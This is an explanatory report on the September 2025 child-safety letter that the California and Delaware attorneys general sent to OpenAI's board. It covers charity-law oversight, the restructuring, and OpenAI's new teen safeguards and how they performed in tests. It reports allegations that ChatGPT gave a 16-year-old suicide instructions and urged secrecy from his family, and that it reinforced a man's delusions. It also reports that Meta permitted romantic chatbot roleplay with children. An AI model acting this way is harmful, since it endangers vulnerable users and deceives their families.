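# The California and Delaware attorneys general's September 2025 child-safety warning to OpenAI

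## Why did two state attorneys general have power over OpenAI?

On 5 September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, wrote to the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. They cited recent deaths that news reports had linked to chatbots and said OpenAI's safeguards had not worked. They added that OpenAI's charitable mission gave it a duty to deploy its technology safely, and that their offices would enforce that duty. According to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, the two officials had spent months reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business and had met the company's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, earlier that week.

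An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. Eleven days before the September letter, 44 attorneys general from both parties had warned OpenAI and other AI companies about chatbots and children. Bonta and Jennings had a further power under charity law, because the parent of the OpenAI companies was a charity incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. The charity's stated purpose concerned the technology that OpenAI was selling.

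### A business under a charity's control

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, incorporated OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) in 2015 as a research laboratory. Its charitable mission, according to its amended articles of incorporation, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit raised $137 million in cash donations, according to OpenAI (2024), but by 2019 it expected to need about $10 billion.

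To raise that money, the board created a subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a negotiated cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

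The structure later gained more layers. *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) describes them as they stood in September 2025. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, and controlled the for-profit side through it. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit business. Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The business's operating agreement put the duty to the mission before any obligation to make a profit, and investors were warned that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

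The directors of a charity were ultimately answerable for ChatGPT, so anyone with the power to hold them to their duties could also influence the business.

### What each office could do

A charity has no shareholders who can sue directors for neglecting their interests, and the public it serves is usually too large and scattered to go to court, so states rely on the attorney general to hold the directors to account. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the state's attorney general "serves as the representative of beneficiaries of nonprofit entities". The department considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity".

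Delaware case law gives some force to the attorney general's role. *An Open Letter* (2025), from Not for Private Gain, a coalition opposed to OpenAI's plans, relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The corporation has no power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, even if disinterested directors approve it.

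The California attorney general's powers come from statute as well as case law. The Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act gives him primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets (California Government Code § 12598). He may investigate a charity's transactions and relationships (§ 12588) and go to court to compel compliance. A court may not modify or end a charitable trust unless he is a party to the case (§ 12591). Bonta read the Act as covering OpenAI even though it was incorporated in Delaware. In the memorandum he later signed with OpenAI, he invoked his authority over out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California (California Attorney General, 2025).

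Either official could object to a restructuring, sue to block it, or agree not to object in return for conditions. Such lawsuits have succeeded. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, and the court found that even a premium price would not make up for the loss of control. Bonta and Jennings eventually chose conditions, and in October 2025 they consented by promising not to object.

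No court ever decided how much power the attorneys general had over OpenAI. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, the company's lawyers declined to argue about the scope of his authority, or about whether Delaware's law displaced California's on the nonprofit's internal affairs. They wrote that such arguments were "not profitably addressed" while the two sides were cooperating. They did say that California's statute on the sale of nonprofit health facilities, the basis for state action against hospital and insurer conversions in the 1990s, did not apply. A lawsuit would have been risky for both sides, but delay alone would have hurt only OpenAI.

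The attorneys general's power was also limited because they supervise charities, while ordinary companies answer to their shareholders. Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2025) concludes that the two offices could oversee OpenAI's business only to the extent that the nonprofit's board controlled it. If the nonprofit gave up control, they would lose their charity-law oversight of ChatGPT.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

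Pressure on the two offices began before OpenAI had published any plan. After the nonprofit's board fired and then reinstated Altman as chief executive in November 2023, the consumer group Public Citizen wrote repeatedly to both attorneys general to ask for an investigation (The Markup, 2025). In September 2024, amid reports that OpenAI meant to become a for-profit company, Public Citizen (2024) told Bonta that a conversion would require OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to charitable use. It cited the conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross of California as the precedent.

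Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024. In a letter to OpenAI's lawyers, quoted in Axios's *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), she asked to see the terms of any transaction before it closed, so that charitable assets did not pass "to private interests without due consideration". She later hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024) reported that Bonta's office was in preliminary talks with the company by early November, and that the value of OpenAI's intellectual property was likely to be a central issue. The office also asked OpenAI for information late that year, but MarketBeat reported that in April 2025 the office would still neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

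On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published its plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", so the nonprofit would no longer be in charge. The nonprofit would receive valuable shares in the PBC, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

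Two days later Jennings told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to stop the conversion that she was reviewing the changes, Business Standard reported. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now owned a rival company. Meta, another competitor, had urged Bonta to stop the conversion. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join Musk's case, saying it did not see how the action served the public interest of the state (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

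### The critics' case

Two petitions reached the attorneys general that month. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, led by the San Francisco Foundation, told Bonta that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets. They wanted the assets properly valued and given to charities independent of the company. The Not For Private Gain coalition wrote to both officials on 17 April and published its letter six days later. Goldman (2025) counted more than 30 signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz also signed.

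The coalition's argument starts from the wording of OpenAI's mission, which is that AGI should benefit humanity. Building AGI is only one means to that end. The signatories argued that a better competitive position therefore cannot justify the restructuring unless it also serves the mission. They reminded the attorneys general that Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that the existing structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. He cited control by the nonprofit, directors with a duty to the mission, a majority-independent board, capped profits, and AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The December plan put most of that list in doubt. It would replace a duty to the public that two elected officials could enforce with a duty to balance interests that only shareholders could enforce, and shareholders have every reason to tilt the balance towards returns.

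The coalition also believed that no price could make the exchange fair. The signatories asked the attorneys general to imagine a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

The coalition's own letter lists failings that occurred under nonprofit control, including reports of hurried safety testing and an unkept promise to devote a fifth of OpenAI's computing power to a safety team. This is awkward for the coalition because the list could be read as proof that the structure never worked. The signatories answered that a breached commitment should be enforced, and that removing it would leave nothing to enforce. Bonta and Jennings took a similar position in September, when they treated the charitable mission as a source of present obligations about how ChatGPT behaves.

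### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that had drawn most of the criticism and decided that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI (2025) credits the change to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two offices, while Delaware says it followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides agree that the attorneys general mattered, but the talks were private and OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, under which the for-profit arm would become a PBC and ordinary stock would replace the capped returns. It called the revised plan a recapitalization.

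OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta dated 15 May, answered the petition of 9 April. The company's lawyers wrote that much of the petition attacked a plan that no longer existed. Under the current plan, they said, the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time. They also denied that any charitable assets had been diverted, saying that the nonprofit's main asset was its stake in the business and that it had received fair value, based on an independent valuation, for the assets it transferred in 2019. They pointed out that charities may lawfully control companies that make money for others, and gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser.

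Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, much of it on AI, and neither had a charitable mission. The lawyers' underlying argument was that if OpenAI could not raise comparable sums, companies with no duty to the public would end up controlling AGI.

By then the two sides were arguing about what "control" meant. The coalition pointed out in its May update that even a controlling shareholder can ordinarily choose directors but cannot tell them what to do. Whoever appointed them, the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others affected, as OpenAI's own letter confirms. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The coalition therefore wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to require directors to put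 the mission first. The critics had the stronger argument here, because the power to appoint directors is worth much less if the law requires those directors to weigh the mission against profit. OpenAI would have to negotiate any such clause with the attorneys general.

### Why OpenAI needed their consent

Those negotiations were still going on in September, when Bonta and Jennings reminded the board in their letter that the recapitalization "is subject to review" (quoted in Singer, Stempson and colleagues, *Too Much Chatter?*, 2025). OpenAI did not give California formal notice of the transaction until 10 and 13 October.

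OpenAI could lose funding if the attorneys general blocked its restructuring. Investors who put in money in 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not convert within two years. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI acknowledged that recent investors had insisted on the right to withdraw funding commitments, or redeem their money with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. Others had declined to invest because OpenAI could not offer traditional equity. Employees also held capped interests, while competitors could offer them ordinary shares. The revised plan seems to have satisfied at least one large backer. The Decoder (2025) reported Altman as saying that the Japanese group SoftBank had reaffirmed an investment of up to $30 billion.

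Ordinary shares would also make it easier for OpenAI to hold a public offering, the sale of stock on an exchange, which would have been hard with individually negotiated profit caps. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats these ambitions as a likely reason why the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI. An objection from either state, or a lawsuit lasting a year or two, could have made OpenAI miss its investors' deadline even if the company eventually won.

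## Which deaths prompted the letter, and what did it say?

Bonta and Jennings cited two cases in the September letter. One was the "heartbreaking death by suicide of one young Californian", 16-year-old Adam Raine, after long exchanges with an OpenAI chatbot. The other was "a similarly disturbing murder-suicide in Connecticut", as quoted by WHYY. Only the first case involved a child, as the man in Connecticut was 56.

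### The two cases

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court. The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* gives both dates.

Most of what the public knew beyond that came from the parents' complaint. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT, then running a model called GPT-4o, gave their son explicit instructions for suicide. They also alleged that it urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family, according to Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death*. They blamed this on OpenAI's decision to put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o in 2024, according to a Newsmax report carried by the radio station WJBC. The complaint quotes the boy's conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it stronger than a bare accusation,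 but the parents' lawyers chose the quotations.

The attorneys general wrote ten days after the Raines sued, before OpenAI had answered in court. In its November 2025 answer, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It blamed misuse of the product and cited terms of use that barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It also said that, according to the full chat history, ChatGPT had told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines can use the same figure to ask why the conversations continued if the software detected signs of danger that often. Both sides rely on the same chat history and disagree mainly about what caused the death and who was responsible.

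The attorneys general had less evidence in the Connecticut case. In August 2025 a man killed his mother and then himself. The Wall Street Journal reported late that month that ChatGPT had fuelled his paranoia, according to Awesome Capital's *States warn OpenAI of 'serious concerns' with chatbot* (2025), a repost of an article in The Hill. As of 5 September, no one had alleged this in court. The mother's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about her. Causation is hard to prove in such a case because a paranoid person may already have delusions before using a chatbot and may also pick up new ones from it.

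Some press coverage made the letter sound more focused on children than it was. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) referred to the deaths of "several young people", and the Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* referred to young people committing suicide or murder. Bonta and Jennings stressed the danger to minors, but the killer in Connecticut was middle-aged, so parental controls and settings for teenagers could not have helped him or his mother.

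### The August letter

Both attorneys general had already signed a warning to the industry, sent on 25 August, the day before the Raines sued. That letter does not mention Adam Raine or any specific complaint about ChatGPT.

Its main subject was Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Reuters had reported on internal Meta documents that approved AI assistants which "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The signatories wrote that they were "uniformly revolted". Many of them had also written to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexualised content. The signatories also cited two lawsuits against other companies. In one, the plaintiffs alleged that a highly sexualised chatbot had steered a teenager towards suicide. In the other, they alleged that a chatbot from Character.AI, which offers artificial companions, had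 hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents. Meta said it had since removed the language about romantic conversations from its policy.

The signatories wrote that the conduct of Meta's assistants appeared to break their states' criminal laws, and that a company could not excuse it by saying a machine was responsible. They added that companies that profit from children's use of their products have a legal obligation to those children "as consumers". They admitted that government watchdogs had moved too slowly on social media and promised not to repeat the mistake. The letter ends with "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

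"Knowingly" is a demanding standard, but it fitted Meta, whose employees had written the offending policy down. Jonathan Skrmetti, the attorney general of Tennessee and one of the letter's four sponsors, drew the same distinction in his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). He said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is another matter when the people running a company adopt guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". Nobody had accused OpenAI of writing a policy like Meta's. The Raines' case was about how OpenAI had designed and launched its product, which is closer to the kind of failure Skrmetti called fixable, although their claim that the company put profit first would make it a deliberate choice.

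Reports differ over how many attorneys general signed, but the document published by the National Association of Attorneys General has 44 signatories (NAAG, 2025). They describe themselves as the attorneys general of "44 jurisdictions" and come from 42 states and two territories, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Bonta and Jennings are both among them. The figure of 45 comes from phrases such as Townhall's "Bonta and 44 attorneys general", which counts Bonta twice.

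The National Association of Attorneys General sent the letter on the signatories' behalf to 13 addressees: OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Apple, xAI, Anthropic, Perplexity AI, and the companion chatbot makers Nomi AI, Chai AI, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Luka and Replika. Replika is a Luka product, so the list covers 12 companies. In its press release, the association acknowledged that the coalition proposed no specific enforcement action, and presented the letter as notice of the coalition's "vigilance".

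### What Bonta and Jennings wrote

The file name of Townhall's copy of the September letter indicates that the August letter came with it. The August letter had gone to the chief executives of several companies. Bonta and Jennings sent the September letter to one company, OpenAI, and addressed it to the board, whose duties under charity law their offices could enforce.

The officials reminded the board of that week's meeting with OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, where they had "conveyed in the strongest terms that safety is a non-negotiable priority", especially for children. They set the meeting in the context of their review of the recapitalization, which by their account was already concerned with "ensuring rigorous and robust oversight of OpenAI's safety mission". The review was months old when the Raines sued, though The Center Square's report that Bonta was investigating OpenAI after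 the lawsuit could give the impression that the lawsuit had started the inquiry.

The attorneys general noted that OpenAI's founding documents list the safe use of AI among the company's goals. They wrote that reports of dangerous interactions between AI products and users, "particularly minors", had brought the difficulty of carrying out that mission "into acute focus". Referring to the deaths in California and Connecticut, they concluded, "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work." They called the deaths "unacceptable" and said they had shaken public confidence in OpenAI and its industry.

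In a passage quoted by Singer and colleagues, the attorneys general wrote that before OpenAI gets to benefiting humanity, it needs adequate safety measures "to not harm". In a sharper statement of his own the same day, Bonta said, "Humanity includes children," and described his "extreme dismay" at OpenAI's current approach to safety.

The attorneys general said that their teams had asked OpenAI for information about its current safety precautions and governance, and that they expected immediate remedial action. They wrote that OpenAI and the wider industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. They said OpenAI's charitable mission required it to ensure safe deployment "proactively and transparently", and that this duty would be "required and enforced by our respective offices".

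This duty is broader than the one in the August letter, whose signatories promised to punish companies that knowingly harmed children. Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI's board to prevent harm to users of any age, whether or not anyone at the company had intended it or known about it. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, replied that OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing their concerns.

### Does the argument hold?

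In the letter, the attorneys general argue that OpenAI's charitable mission requires it to deploy AI safely, that their offices enforce that mission, and that the deaths show OpenAI's safety measures are falling short. They conclude that safety belongs in the review of the recapitalization.

OpenAI's own words give good support to the claim that its mission requires safe deployment. In May 2025 its lawyers assured Bonta that the whole enterprise would remain committed to "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity", so the company could hardly tell him in September that safety was not part of its purpose. It could have argued more narrowly that the mission concerns AGI, and that ChatGPT in 2025 was not AGI by OpenAI's definition. But a charity that exists to make a future technology benefit everyone has a weak claim to be doing so if its present technology hurts people. How a company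 handles its current systems is also among the best available evidence of how it will handle more powerful ones.

It is harder to say how much safety the mission requires. Bonta said in his statement that "one child harmed is one too many". The concern is easy to share, but as a legal standard this would rule out almost any product used by millions of teenagers, including one that helped far more of them than it harmed. A mission to benefit all of humanity seems to call for some weighing of benefits against harms. The letter's phrase, "adequate safety measures", is more workable, but it leaves open what counts as adequate.

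No court had yet tested the attorneys general's power to enforce OpenAI's mission. A dispute over whether charity law could govern a chatbot's behaviour would have arisen only if the two offices had tried to force a change that OpenAI refused to make.

The letter is most open to criticism for its evidence about the deaths. Bonta and Jennings accurately referred to "reports" of dangerous interactions, since they had a newspaper's account of one case and a newly filed complaint in the other. Yet they wrote that the safeguards "did not work" as though they had established it. If they meant only that measures meant to protect people in distress failed to protect these people, the deaths are strong evidence, provided the accounts of the conversations are broadly right. But two unexamined cases could not show that better safeguards would have saved them, or that ChatGPT caused the deaths. Nor could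 they show how often the safeguards succeeded, because a conversation that ends with someone getting help seldom reaches a newspaper or a court.

On 2 September, three days before the letter, OpenAI announced that it would change how ChatGPT responded to people in crisis and strengthen protections for teenagers. OpenAI did not admit fault, but the announcement made it difficult to argue that its existing measures were good enough. The attorneys general were asking questions and calling for corrections as part of a review, which requires far less proof than a judgment against the company. Their requests for information were a sensible way to check whether the press reports were right.

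Even if all this is granted, the officials gave too little argument for connecting these cases to the restructuring. Both occurred while the nonprofit fully controlled OpenAI's business, so they cannot show that the recapitalization would make ChatGPT more dangerous, and a defender of the plan could say that they had nothing to do with corporate form. They do suggest that a charity's control on paper is not enough to make a product safe. If so, it would have been a mistake to approve a new structure merely because the nonprofit stayed in charge, and the two offices had reason to ask who inside OpenAI could demand safety measures or stop a release. Bonta and Jennings seem to have had something like this in mind when they wrote of making safety "a governing force". On that reading, the deaths are relevant to the terms of the restructuring but are not an argument against restructuring itself.

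### Charity law and consumer protection

A critic could accept every step of this argument and still think the two officials chose the wrong law. States normally use consumer-protection law when a product harms its users, and the August letter relied on it in part. That law applies to every company that sells a chatbot, while the charity-law argument applied only to OpenAI, even though Meta's written policies had first alarmed the 44 attorneys general. The two states were therefore pressing hardest on the company that had committed itself to a public purpose, which could teach the founders of the next AI company to avoid making such a promise. The pending review also gave the officials influence over ChatGPT without requiring them to prove a violation to a judge.

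OpenAI had chosen to be a charity, had raised money from donors on that basis, and was now asking to change the arrangement, so the complaint about unequal treatment is only partly fair. Charity law also let Bonta and Jennings ask how OpenAI would make decisions about safety in future, before the new structure existed. Consumer law is poorly suited to that. Florida used it in 2026, in a lawsuit described in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state alleged that OpenAI and Altman had knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. To win on those allegations, a state has to show what the company knew and hid, usually after the harm has occurred. A state could use both kinds of law.

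The lack of a judge is a more serious concern. In a negotiated review, the company's main protection against an unreasonable demand is refusing and going to court, and OpenAI could not easily accept the delay. That is a reason to make such demands specific and public. The September letter was public but not very specific.

### Was it a threat to block the restructuring?

Bonta and Jennings wanted "immediate" action, but the passages that the officials or the press quoted from the letter set no deadline for OpenAI to reply or change anything. The attorneys general also gave no measure of success, such as a test that ChatGPT had to pass or a failure rate it had to stay below. They promised enforcement without naming a penalty.

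Officials have been more specific elsewhere than in the September letter. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 12 other addressees about what they called "sycophantic" and "delusional" outputs. In the version published by the Iowa Attorney General, they defined a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. They listed the safeguards they wanted and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025). A California bill that Bonta endorsed soon after the September letter proposed penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of its rules on companion chatbots for children.

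The Financial Times nevertheless wrote that the two attorneys general "threaten to block" OpenAI's restructuring, and that safety had to improve before they would approve it. Miller (2025), at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote more mildly that the change "could be in jeopardy". The quoted parts of the letter are milder still. "As we continue our dialogue related to OpenAI's recapitalization plan," Bonta and Jennings wrote, "we must work to accelerate and amplify safety". They addressed OpenAI there almost as a partner, and they did not say in any of the quoted passages that they would withhold consent.

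The Financial Times's reading is a reasonable inference. The officials had called safety non-negotiable, reminded the board that the plan was subject to their review, and promised to enforce the mission, so OpenAI's directors would have understood what could follow without an explicit threat. Such a threat would have obliged the two offices to decide what improvement would satisfy them, and might have pushed OpenAI to contest their authority. Bonta himself pointed to the connection later that month, in an interview reported in Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He noted that the company had an incentive beyond user safety to change ChatGPT because his office and Jennings's were still reviewing its restructuring.

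## How did OpenAI respond, and do its new safeguards work?

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, replied on the day of the September letter. Arab News reported that he promised to address the attorneys general's concerns, offered sympathy to the families and called safety "our highest priority". In the remarks it quoted, he announced no new measures and did not comment on the claim that OpenAI's safeguards had failed.

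Later that month Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, met Bonta. In an interview in Insurance Journal on 23 September, Bonta said he was "encouraged" and thought Altman was "authentically committed" to dealing with the problems and the company was working quickly. He also wanted OpenAI to verify users' ages and analyse how the events in the Raine case came about. Bonta was mostly judging plans, because OpenAI's parental controls did not launch until 29 September.

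### What was new after the letter?

OpenAI had promised several of the changes before Bonta and Jennings wrote to the company. Before the Raines sued, it had added break reminders to long sessions and acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. On the day of the lawsuit, it promised parental controls in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said it would launch the controls within a month and include alerts to parents.

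The dates below come from OpenAI's own announcements, except for the start of routing, which its head of ChatGPT explained in late September.

| Date | What OpenAI did | When it first announced the measure or its plans |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Promised parental controls | Before the letter |
| 2 September 2025 | Promised alerts to parents, the routing of distressed conversations to other models, and an expert council | Before the letter |
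| **5 September 2025** | **Received the September letter** | |
| 16 September 2025 | Announced age prediction, blocked hours for teenagers and possible contact with the police | After the letter |
| Late September 2025 | Began testing the routing of sensitive messages | Before the letter |
| 29 September 2025 | Launched parental controls and alerts | Before the letter, apart from blocked hours |
| 3 October 2025 | Updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress | Before the letter |
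| 14 October 2025 | Named the members of its expert council | Before the letter |
| 18 December 2025 | Added under-18 rules to its Model Spec | After the letter |
| 20 January 2026 | Announced the rollout of age prediction | After the letter |
| 7 May 2026 | Launched Trusted Contact, an alert system for adults | Before the letter, as an idea under consideration |
| 14 May 2026 | Described "safety summaries" that carry warning signs between conversations | After the letter, though research on the problem had begun |
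| 18 August 2026 | Launched ChatGPT for Teens | After the letter |

OpenAI's clearest change of policy came on 16 September. In August it had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it might refer a teenager's case to the police in a rare emergency if it could not reach a parent. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) explained that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, while giving adults wide freedom.

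### Parental controls and alerts

To use the controls, a parent sends an invitation from ChatGPT's settings and the teenager, who must be at least 13, accepts it. A teenager can also invite a parent. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT will not work, and switch off voice mode, image generation and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. The parent can also stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) does not list an option for parents to read those conversations.

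Linking also brought stricter limits on graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals. Only the parent could relax these limits. The teenager could unlink the account at any time, but OpenAI would then notify the parent.

Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds them, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepted that this would cause some false alarms but argued that they were better than not alerting parents. Its help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI may also notify parents if it bans a linked account.

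OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) said that the company had consulted some future council members on which controls to build first and how to word the alerts. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reported that none of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention, an odd gap given the concerns about ChatGPT and suicide. The council only advises, and OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions.

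Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, has tested the alerts twice. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) reported that OpenAI had developed the controls with the nonprofit, and one of the nonprofit's directors called them "a good starting point" at the launch. Less than a month later, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that alerts had frequently arrived more than 24 hours after the conversations that should have triggered them, and it rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers.

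The second round of tests, in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, ran from July to September 2026. Testers posing as teenagers entered more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched its teen version and half after. To test the alerts, they set up more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. In conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, they followed scripts in which a teenager plainly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder, but no parent received an alert.

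OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and updated its help page to say so. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, so their missing alerts are weak evidence of a fault in detection. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, but Common Sense Media did not say how many. A parent who links an account during a crisis would still want to know about the delay.

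Accounts with a longer history did produce alerts. Before the August launch, testers spent several weeks using an account registered to a 13-year-old. It generated two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. On a similar account after the launch, two alerts arrived within an hour of the testing on those topics. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of a single disclosure. That would explain the results, but four alerts are limited evidence for it. Testers also could not tell whether the software had missed the other conversations or human reviewers had decided not to send an alert.

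The controls also depend on families choosing to use them. A critic quoted by Consumer Reports objected that they leave parents to manage risks OpenAI should have removed. A teenager can avoid the controls by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures for how many had linked accounts. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave a better answer that August, when she told Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, that the teen version should be safe "even if you don't use parental controls". That requires OpenAI to know which users are teenagers.

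### How does ChatGPT decide who is under 18?

Users who give an age between 13 and 17 get teen settings automatically. For everyone else OpenAI relies on age prediction. Its software considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how usage changes over time and the age the user gave, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The help page that Common Sense Media quotes also lists the general topics of a user's conversations as a factor.

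If the software estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to violent or gory content, risky challenges, unhealthy dieting, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI says it applies the same limits when the estimate is uncertain. An adult given teen settings can appeal by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification service.

A 15-year-old who gives her real age but never links a parent's account gets the teen settings, but her parents will not receive an alert if she writes about suicide. Altman promised that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a teenager with suicidal thoughts, but that would do little for her unless OpenAI could find her parents without a linked account.

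If she says she is 19, ChatGPT will use adult settings until age prediction identifies her as a likely minor. It should still direct her to a crisis line and refuse to help her harm herself, since those rules apply to users of any age. But it may discuss suicide with her in fiction, which Altman said it should do for adults but not for teenagers. If the software later moves her to teen settings, she would have to pass the selfie check to leave them.

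Common Sense Media tested something close to this second case. Over seven days, testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to enter roughly 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty, summer camps and similar subjects. They also wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to teen settings.

The accounts were new and the testers were imitating children, so OpenAI's software may have lacked the longer-term patterns it uses to estimate age. The test cannot measure how many real teenagers the software misses. The result is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to use teen settings when in doubt, because a user who says she is 13 gives the company strong reason to doubt that she is 19.

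OpenAI gave no error rate for the software when it announced the rollout. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky were still asking in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well it detected users who had given false ages. The missing figures also matter to adults, because if OpenAI sets the software to catch more teenagers, it will usually restrict more adults by mistake and ask more of them for a selfie. OpenAI says appealing a restriction is quick and simple. Altman conceded that asking adults for identification in some cases would compromise their privacy, but called it "a worthy tradeoff".

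Alerts pose a different privacy risk, since strangers may review a teenager's most personal messages and then contact a parent who is part of the problem. OpenAI says it shares only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the teenager, which limits embarrassment but does not help a teenager who is afraid of the person receiving the alert.

### Does ChatGPT respond better to people in distress?

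OpenAI began testing its routing system in late September 2025. When a message touches on a sensitive or emotional subject, the system can pass it to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or to a version of GPT-5 meant for such conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and applies to individual messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI used reasoning models because they had followed its safety rules more consistently in tests.

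OpenAI also updated the default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It published the results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, so this would be over a million people a week.

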